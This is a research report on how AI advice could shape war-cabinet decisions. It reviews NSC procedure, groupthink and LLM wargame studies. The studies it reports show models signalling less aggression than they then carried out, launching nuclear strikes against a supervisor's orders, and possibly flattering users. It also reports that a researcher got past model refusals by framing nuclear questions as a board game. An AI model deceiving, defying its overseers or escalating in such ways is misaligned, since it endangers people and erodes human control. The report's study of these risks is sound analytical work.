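# AI advice and group decisions about going to war

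## How governments decide on war and where AI advice enters

The decision to start or join an armed conflict, which scholars call the resort to force, usually rests with a political leader and a small circle of advisers. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such groups for more than half a century and found recurring failings. Members conform to one another, defer to the highest-status member, or bargain on behalf of the agencies they run. AI systems can now write intelligence summaries, estimate what an adversary will do, and draft military options. Many of these systems are large language models, which are trained on text and produce answers and arguments in ordinary language. How their advice will affect these group failings is an open question.

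Nobody has run an experiment on a real war cabinet with an AI adviser. The evidence comes from studies of individuals and ordinary groups, from historical cases, and from wargames, where people or AI models play the decision-makers in a simulated conflict. The outcome that matters is escalation, meaning any step that makes a conflict more intense or wider, from a threat up to nuclear use.

### The people in the room and the paper that reaches them

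The US National Security Council (NSC) is a well-documented example of a decision group, meaning the leader and advisers who deliberate together on a crisis. President Trump set out its current form in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The president chairs the council, and its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, the treasury and energy, the attorney general, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. The director of national intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who bring the intelligence and military advice, normally attend but do not have a vote.

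Votes count for little at the top because the president "clearly holds final decisionmaking authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2017). The president may also listen to people who have no seat on the council. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, counts an informal circle of advisers, inside or outside government, as one of the four components of the NSC system.

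Options reach the president in stages. Policy Coordination Committees, staffed mostly by officials at the assistant secretary level, write the options and analysis. A Deputies Committee checks their work. The Principals Committee, roughly the cabinet's security members without the president, then turns it into recommendations. It reaches consensus only if every voting attendee backs the same option or formally abstains. Disputes go to the full NSC. Under the 2025 memorandum, the NSC staff must also give the president a "sufficiently broad menu" of workable options.

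Much of the narrowing of options happens before the president considers them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, argues that agencies can effectively veto options that threaten their interests, so the president often sees only those that every agency can accept. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, describes how options can also be lost in military planning. If the Pentagon plans an operation without involving the State Department, the diplomatic ways out disappear from the options paper, and the president has no way of noticing.

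Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House dismissed her in April 2025, so this is an insider's account but also an aggrieved one. Curlee claims that staff cuts had left the council with fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, and that the regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed. If that is right, the official chart describes a process that has partly stopped. A staff this small would probably also welcome software that drafts the paper, though Curlee does not argue this.

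### Conformity, deference, bargaining, and the opposite of conformity

One way group decisions fail is through conformity, best known as "groupthink". The psychologist Irving Janis adopted this existing word in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which examined foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He used it to describe a cohesive group's drive for agreement overriding its critical appraisal of the options. Such a group plays down the weaknesses of its favoured plan, overestimates the odds of success and never seriously considers the alternatives. Laboratory studies have not reliably shown that cohesive groups make worse decisions, but the faults of deliberation that Janis listed recur in case studies of bad decisions.

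People can defer to authority even outside a group. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), an experimenter told 40 subjects to give a man in another room what appeared to be electric shocks of increasing strength, and 26 continued to the highest level. A partial replication by Jerry Burger in 2009 found obedience only slightly lower, but critics who have studied Milgram's records dispute how many subjects believed the shocks were real. Unlike a laboratory volunteer, a cabinet secretary has a reputation to protect and can resign, but may still withhold an objection because of who is speaking. If officials consult an AI, they might defer to it in the same way. This risk is usually called automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output when it is wrong and the user could have known better.

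In bureaucratic bargaining, policy emerges from agencies pressing their own interests and views. The political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic statement of the idea in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and expanded it in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In his account, a blockade or an air strike may result from the competing demands of the navy, the air force, the diplomats and the White House, and be something that none of them would have designed alone. The idea remains a standard tool, but critics since Stephen Krasner in 1972 have objected that it underrates the power of the president, who appoints the bargainers and can overrule them.

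A group can also fail by agreeing too little. Mintz and Wayne (2016), in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use "polythink" for a group so divided that it cannot agree on a coherent policy. Its members leak information to undermine each other, frame the same facts in opposite ways, and either reach no decision or settle for the little they can all accept. One of their examples is the timetable for leaving Iraq, where President Obama had promised 16 months, some commanders wanted 23, and the administration chose 19. Mintz and Wayne treat groupthink and polythink as the two ends of a continuum, with sound deliberation somewhere towards the middle. Groups at both ends tend to consider few options, because a conforming group never looks for more and a quarrelling group discards some to keep the argument manageable.

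The effect of AI advice would depend on the group receiving it. Software that generates extra options might help a group that agrees too readily but harm one that already has six plans and can't decide. Neither condition consistently favors war or peace. A cohesive group can agree on restraint as well as on attack, and paralysis can keep a state out of a war or keep it from ending one.

### Where the software comes in

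*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two general ways in which AI could affect whether states resort to force. One is automated self-defence, in which a system works out a response and carries it out by itself. For example, autonomous underwater vehicles from two navies might meet and escalate, or a program might respond to a cyberattack before any official had heard of it. The other is decision support, in which a system supplies predictions, options or recommendations while people keep the final decision. This report is about decision support, because when a system acts alone there is no group for it to influence.

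Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable". They reason that governments already use AI for other important judgements, that war planning consists largely of prediction, and that no state will want to fall behind its rivals. Later in the same article, they concede that the proposal "remains speculative". Their stronger argument is that AI already contributes indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information that reaches leaders.

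"AI advice" covers at least four different things. Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan and the National Security Council is meeting.

- A summary of intelligence condenses the reporting, for instance on what the Chinese navy has done since midnight. Its characteristic fault is omission, which a reader cannot detect without going back to the raw reports.
- A forecast puts a likelihood on something that has not happened yet, say a 30 per cent chance that Chinese ships fire on an American convoy. Events can in principle show whether a forecaster is any good, but it takes many forecasts, and a single crisis supplies few.
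- A list of options sets out what the government could do: escort merchant ships, impose sanctions, strike a port, wait. Leaders can ask for something that is missing from the list, but they have to think of it first.
- A recommendation picks one course and gives reasons.

An AI summary may have more influence than an AI recommendation, even though the recommendation comes closer to the decision. Officials can recognize a recommendation, and if they know it came from a machine, they can argue with it or ignore it. A summary enters at the bottom of the committee system. By the time its contents reach the president, they may have passed through three documents and carry an agency's letterhead, with no sign that software was used to select the reports that mattered.

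### The Carnegie workshop

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Chivvis and Kavanagh took a group of technology and regional experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They gave the group an imaginary AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences. They then looked at how AI might affect the speed of decisions, groupthink, the influence of agencies, and misperception.

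The AI assistant slowed the experts down, although Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, had argued that AI could help commanders decide faster. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it proposed what it did, and to compare its output with the judgement of the human specialists at the table. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the experts had to be convinced that its advice was worth considering. Chivvis and Kavanagh identify fakery as a second source of delay. Their scenario included a false video of Taiwan's president under arrest by Chinese security forces. Officials would need time to establish that it was false, while the public might already be demanding a tougher response.

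Delay can help if the group uses it to question its assumptions. The workshop's findings on groupthink suggest that an AI assistant could support this by attacking the favoured plan, raising unfamiliar ideas or checking that the group had considered the main alternatives. But the group could equally end up agreeing with whatever the assistant says. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the outcome depends largely on how much confidence the group has in the system, and they expect time pressure to make going along with it more tempting. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, which describes deference to authority at least as much as groupthink. The two can reinforce each other, since people who each defer to the same source will appear to agree with one another.

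They also expect AI to change how much influence each agency has. A system reflects the assumptions of the people who build it, and the departments with the most money will probably build the best ones. If the Department of Defense owns the strongest system, the department's views could carry more weight in a crisis. Whether that made war more likely would depend on what the department was advising at the time.

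Chivvis and Kavanagh think misperception is the clearest path to escalation. They told the experts that China had reportedly put an AI deep into its decision process and taken the human out. The experts then found Chinese intentions very hard to read, because an aggressive move might be a deliberate choice, the intended behaviour of a system, or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh think leaders would tend to assume intent. They cite a separate experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for the accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon was AI-enabled than when only a human operator was involved.

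This evidence is limited because it comes from one expert discussion of one scenario. No comparison group worked through the blockade without an assistant, and Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how many experts took part. The assistant did not exist, so nobody could be impressed or misled by its actual output. The demand to know how the system worked and the trouble with reading Chinese intentions arose during the discussion, but the passages on groupthink and agency influence are mostly reasoning about what "could" happen. The experts' suspicion may not be typical either. A panel that has gathered to discuss the effects of AI on crises is primed to question an AI, while a tired cabinet that has used the same software every day for a year might not bother.

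### What a promise of human control covers

Governments have mostly responded to the prospect of AI in war decisions by promising that a human will stay in charge. The best-known promise came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. He also said nobody feared that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

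Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said on television afterwards that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is also looser, because "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control" and "major" excludes the smaller steps by which crises often escalate. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges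 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These promises rule out automated self-defence on a large scale, but they place almost no limits on decision support. A president could still read an AI-written summary, look at an AI forecast, choose from an AI-drafted list and give the order in person without either government breaking its promises.

US nuclear planning guidance from 2024, which Erskine and Miller quote, is a partial exception. It requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes an active part, wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the requirement to the staff work done before a decision. A blueprint that 61 states supported at a military AI summit in Seoul the same year has similar language. But both passages concern only nuclear weapons, the blueprint is not binding, and an analyst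 who approves a machine's summary without reading the underlying reports would presumably count as a human in the loop.

There is even less for conventional war. Erskine and Miller find that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons and have rarely addressed the software that leaders might consult before a war. They suggest this is because such software does not look like part of a weapon and has obvious civilian uses, the deliberations are secret, and no state wants outsiders regulating how it makes decisions.

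They conclude that a human in the loop "is not enough" in the nuclear case, and they ask whether leaders will understand the loop they are in, whether they can control it, and whether there will be only one. The last question matters for group decisions because the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may well build or buy its own system. A president in a crisis could then face several contradictory AI-generated assessments, or a single merged one from which the agencies have already removed the disagreements by bargaining.

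## Do AI models themselves advise escalation?

Researchers have used two methods to study whether AI models advise escalation. Most have put a model in the leader's place in a wargame and watched how far it escalated. A smaller number have described a crisis and asked the model what a government should do. The results appear to conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear weapon in every English-language run of one test, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in another. Much of the difference seems to come from the task the researchers set.

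### Models in the leader's chair

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, eight copies of the same model governed one country each for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly.

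Max Lamparth and colleagues added a comparison with humans the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts play through a US–China crisis in teams, with no nuclear options, and had models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones and a much more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

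On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced a public signal and then chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents by giving the program a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any action at the nuclear level with one that was one to three steps higher on the scale. Only the side that suffered the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

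Payne measured bluffing by comparing what each model signalled with what it then did. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. Gemini matched its signals only half the time overall. GPT-5.2 matched its signals three-quarters of the time, and when it didn't, it usually did less than it had threatened.

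In the result that made headlines, 95 per cent of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic strikes. The 95 per cent may overstate actual nuclear use, because it counts every action at or above the rung for limited nuclear use, and two of the higher rungs are threats. Some games may also have crossed that rung by accident. Even so, there would have to be many such cases before the results showed restraint. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

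GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In the nine games without one, its median peak escalation was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every match against another model. In the 12 games that ended at a fixed turn, its median peak lay between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before launch, and it won six of its eight matches against other models. Claude won six matches out of six without a deadline but only two out of six with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time frame may be dangerous under another. But the deadline games also had grimmer stories. In one, the opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, defeat means the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

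No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 per cent of choices). In an essay about the results, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne wrote that losing models "escalated or died trying". The paper suggests that training may have made capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

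The rules of the game may explain this finding more simply. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got five points ahead won. Conceding therefore automatically lost territory, and the score gave no credit for avoiding a war. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, allies will defect if the leader backs down, and in another, survival "requires decisive nuclear action". A player that made concessions would have been playing badly. The finding is therefore good evidence that the models played to win, but much weaker evidence that they would talk a president out of a compromise.

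### Training data or the rules of the game

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, expected to see the same behaviour but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the players used nuclear weapons after Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

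League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objective a game gives its players rather than from the model's disposition. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to three set-ups with "just a few runs each". Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the missing goal and the freeform moves, and they do not know which mattered. Their second and third versions make a clearer comparison, because the new goal is the only change they describe. But models give different answers to the same prompt, so a handful of runs can easily mislead.

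Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' tendency to escalate to their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or living with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely appear in training data. A model trained on this material would have learned a one-sided view. Rivera and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

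In Payne's scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling. Neither explanation accounts for this difference, because the rules were identical and all three models have presumably learned from much the same strategic literature.

Payne guesses that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but only up to a point, and that a deadline could push it past that point. Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about why models escalate, which is nearly the reverse of what Payne suggests. The guess fits the 2024 study, in which GPT-4-Base, the model without that training, behaved the worst. Perhaps models pick up escalatory ideas from their training text, human feedback suppresses those ideas, and a demanding goal brings them back. This is a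 conjecture, and outsiders cannot inspect how the companies trained these models.

League and Dawson want an experiment that uses one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and varies only whether the game sets the goal and whether the model picks its moves from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. The experiment would help, but its results would apply only to that model, because even a thousand runs of a biased model would measure the bias very precisely without showing that it is a bias.

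Leo Keay's simulations, described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* from RUSI, a London defence think tank, also produced less alarming results than Payne's. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Over hundreds of iterations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war. It usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay gives no rates to compare with Payne's 95 per cent. Both the reading material and the instructions differed from Payne's, so either camp could cite the result as support.

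### What models recommend when asked

The closest thing to a test of advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a nuclear-armed state could avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, shuffled the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

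Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that recommends such threats this often could help make them seem normal. It is hard to judge whether the rate is high, because no human experts answered the same questions.

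A single ranking from dovish to hawkish would not describe these models well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely both to recommend no escalation (58 per cent) and to recommend nuclear use (1.9 per cent). It rejected arms-control cooperation in 69 per cent of answers. Nearly every answer from every model opposed a state building its own nuclear weapons.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also used models as advisers, but got very different results. Each of nine models had to advise a nuclear-armed country on one final move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected a win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent designed the game so that a launch guaranteed victory, and presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a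 nuclear strike.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. In the version where the country is already winning easily and has no need to strike, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs on the English prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much the task matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
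| Payne, no deadline | Play a leader for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Play a leader for 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | Advise on one last move, with orders to win and no risk of retaliation | Launched in every English run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses to a named state | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

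The studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to count as an experiment, but it supports League and Dawson's suspicion that goals matter a great deal. The choice of model matters too, since Opus and GPT-5.2 gave opposite answers to the same prompt from Touchent.

The most recent models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released successors. More capable models are not necessarily more restrained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and models also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

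### How the question changes the answer

An official who consults a model has to name a country, choose a language and supply some facts, and each of these can change the recommendation.

The models' advice varied with the country they were advising. On average, the eight models in the nuclear benchmark chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. These differences may reflect real nuclear policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China that Jensen and colleagues read closely mentioned its policy of no first use.

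An earlier CSIS study, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that those models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. The smallest Llama 3.1 model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two benchmarks used different models and scenarios, but their results may both be correct, since a model could be more likely to recommend ordinary force to Washington than to other capitals and still be less likely to recommend a nuclear threat.

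Language had an even larger effect in Touchent's game. With neither side ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its country was already winning, the rates were 40 per cent and zero. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question, because with an English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese led to far fewer launches than an instruction to reason in English. But just telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, and an official might add such an instruction only to get a more careful answer.

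The facts in the briefing also matter. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o-mini that it led a major power and asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. The prompts combined five stories, modelled on wars of this century, with seven facts that each took one of two values. Chupilkin ran each of the 640 versions 100 times. The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

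Strong public support at home added 26 points to the score, and a high chance of victory added 23. Among the drawbacks, international condemnation had the largest effect but lowered the score by only about 10 points, and heavy civilian deaths in the invaded country had the smallest. The same factors mostly had similar effects on other models' scores, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet oddly gave invasion lower scores when victory was likely. Average scores varied widely, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

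This matters for advice because people supply those inputs. If military planners overrate the chance of a quick victory, as hawkish bias would lead them to, a model that gives so much weight to the chance of victory will produce a recommendation that reflects their own optimism but looks like a second opinion.

Users can also push a model towards caution. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two changes that need no technical skill. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent. They also asked the model to reflect before acting. A prompt to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28 per cent, and a prompt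 to think about de-escalation lowered it by 57 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per change are limited evidence for that. Their experiment also shows how easily a sentence or two can change the result, so a staff officer who wanted a more forceful paper could presumably steer the model that way. Lowering the temperature makes output more predictable, but predictable advice can still be bad. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

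A model may give different answers even to an identical question. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the benchmark's escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

### Cautious advice and a Chinese landing

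All these studies treat less escalatory advice as safer, but a game at George Mason University gives a reason to doubt that. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two versions of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee handled the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait in December 2023. Nine people made up one committee, and GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

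The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down near the strait and Chinese ships harassed it. The human committee authorised lethal force if that was the only way to reach the ship. It later ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, prepared to escort merchant ships through a blockade, and imposed sweeping sanctions. It also told China it would treat an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. GPT-4's committee ordered the navy to act only in self-defence, asked for high-level talks, and limited its sanctions to individual Chinese commanders. It never recommended naval action to keep the strait open.

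China backed down against the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, and kept up its blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The China team had read GPT-4's caution as a lack of commitment. The human committee had also decided not to fight for the islands, but it had told China that taking them would be a serious escalation, without saying whether the United States would defend them. The two committees differed much more in what they signalled than in what they were prepared to do for the islands.

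This was a single game, and Jaffer and Jones list its weaknesses. Americans played China and were not properly cut off from the human committee's discussions, and there was no control group. Different players might have fired on the escorts, and the human committee would then have faced a war. The game cannot show that firmness works better than caution, but it does show that the mildness of a recommendation does not by itself determine whether the outcome is peaceful, because the outcome also depends on what the adversary does.

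The same thing happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. Its opponents learned that it would hold back and pressed on until it lost, although the scoring rewarded them for doing so. Elbaum and Panter's method could not detect this problem. It measured how much their simulated countries escalated but, as they point out, not whether those countries achieved their aims. A country that lost territory but kept a low escalation score would have counted as a success.

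### Playing a leader and advising one

Panda and Reddie think that games played entirely by AI are a poor way to learn about war, because people will make the real decisions. League and Dawson reply that teams of people and machines may make those decisions, so both the machine's contribution and the team's use of it deserve study. On either view, results from models playing leaders do not easily apply to models advising leaders.

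An AI player's choice takes effect at once. The opponent, usually another model, reacts to it, so one reckless move can set off a spiral with nobody to stop it. When Claude chose a nuclear strike in Payne's game, for example, there was no defence secretary to question the consequences. When a model only advises, people decide what to do, and they may reject its recommendation or follow only the part they like.

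Players also have to pick one move from a fixed list, while an adviser can attach conditions. Jensen and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to the escalation questions and 39 per cent of answers to the others. They then mostly combined options from the list or made one depend on another. All 14 answers that rejected the arms-control options proposed cooperating under certain conditions. When a proposal differed from the model's usual earlier choice, it was milder in eight cases and more forceful in four.

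A wargame player also gets its goal from the game's designer, whereas an adviser gets it from the person asking. This difference offers limited reassurance, because a president who asks how to win before Friday has supplied both an objective and a deadline, which seem to have made restrained players aggressive. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person using it, could make that worse.

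Before each move in Payne's tournament, the models forecast what their opponent would do. These forecasts are the part of the tournament that most resembles advice, but they drew little attention. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met, an error that could leave a government unprepared if an adviser made it. Gemini tended to expect more, which could make a pre-emptive strike look prudent even if the adviser never recommended one. But the opponents were other AI models, and the errors might be quite different with a human adversary.

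Some researchers have started to simulate the group as well as the adviser. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulates each group member with a GPT-4o agent, arranging some groups as equals and others as a leader with advisers. It compares these with 406 human groups of equals and 365 human groups with a leader. This setup is closer to a cabinet than two models playing against each other, but it tests how well models imitate a human committee. It doesn't show how a human committee would treat a model's recommendation.

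## Conformity: how one shared assessment can narrow the debate

The Carnegie workshop suggested that a group may end up agreeing with whatever its AI assistant says. A leader would find it hard to tell this kind of agreement from one in which each adviser had reached the same view separately.

### From a first estimate to apparent agreement

The process can start with an anchor, a first number or claim that pulls later judgements towards it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25 per cent of the UN's members, while people who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 per cent. Advisers have good reason to start from an AI estimate that an air strike has a 70 per cent chance of working because, unlike the number on the wheel, it is relevant to their decision.

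Advisers whose own evidence contradicts the shared assessment must then decide whether to mention it. Some stay quiet because they think they are probably wrong, and others because they want to avoid trouble. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors in about 37 per cent of trials. They did so far less often when one actor gave the right answer. People don't worry about offending software, so an AI estimate would mostly silence them by making them doubt themselves. But once the president has quoted the estimate approvingly, objecting to it also means contradicting the president.

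Finally, the leader may mistake the advisers' silence for agreement. If six of them hear the estimate and none objects, the leader may assume that all six endorse it, even though some may have had evidence against it. The advisers can make the same mistake about each other.

### What the doubters knew in 1961

The invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs is the standard case, partly because so many participants later described what they had kept to themselves. The CIA planned to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles and set off the overthrow of Fidel Castro. President Kennedy approved the plan less than three months into his term. The exiles landed on 17 April 1961, and within three days Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured about 1,200.

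In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of the plan and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of ultimate success, and this phrase anchored the debate. General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his team had put the odds at about three in ten, but the paper that went to the White House left out the number. In March Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing, and the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs judged this the best of the new alternatives but still thought the original plan more likely to work. Senior civilians do not seem to have noticed that preference.

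Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been an infantry colonel and war planner in Asia during the Second World War. He wrote in his memoirs that he knew such a small brigade had no chance, but did not tell Kennedy because he was no longer a soldier. His deputy, Chester Bowles, sat in for him at one meeting and was horrified by what he heard, but said nothing there. Bowles put his objections in a memorandum to Rusk, who did not pass it on to the president. When Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked to have his Cuba experts examine the plan, Rusk refused because it was too secret.

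The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, sent Kennedy memoranda opposing the invasion but kept quiet in the Cabinet Room. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him not to push the matter further. In *A Thousand Days* (1965), Schlesinger wrote that the meetings had "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". He believed Kennedy would have cancelled the operation if one senior adviser had opposed it.

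Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting on 4 April, and Fulbright denounced the plan in front of everyone. Kennedy then went round the table asking for opinions. Thomas Mann, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, had argued against an invasion in a February memorandum, but now he supported it.

A few days later, the two men running the operation day to day, Jacob Esterline of the CIA and the Marine colonel Jack Hawkins, went to the home of Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge. They told him the plan would fail and they wanted to resign. Bissell talked them into staying, and there is no sign that he told Kennedy about the visit.

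People who write memoirs after a disaster have a motive to remember having had doubts. Rusk's account rests on his own word, given nearly 30 years later. Bowles, Schlesinger and Mann wrote their memoranda before the landing, so the memoranda are much better evidence.

### What AI might have changed

Everything in the account above is history. What follows is inference, since nobody can rerun 1961 with a language model in the building.

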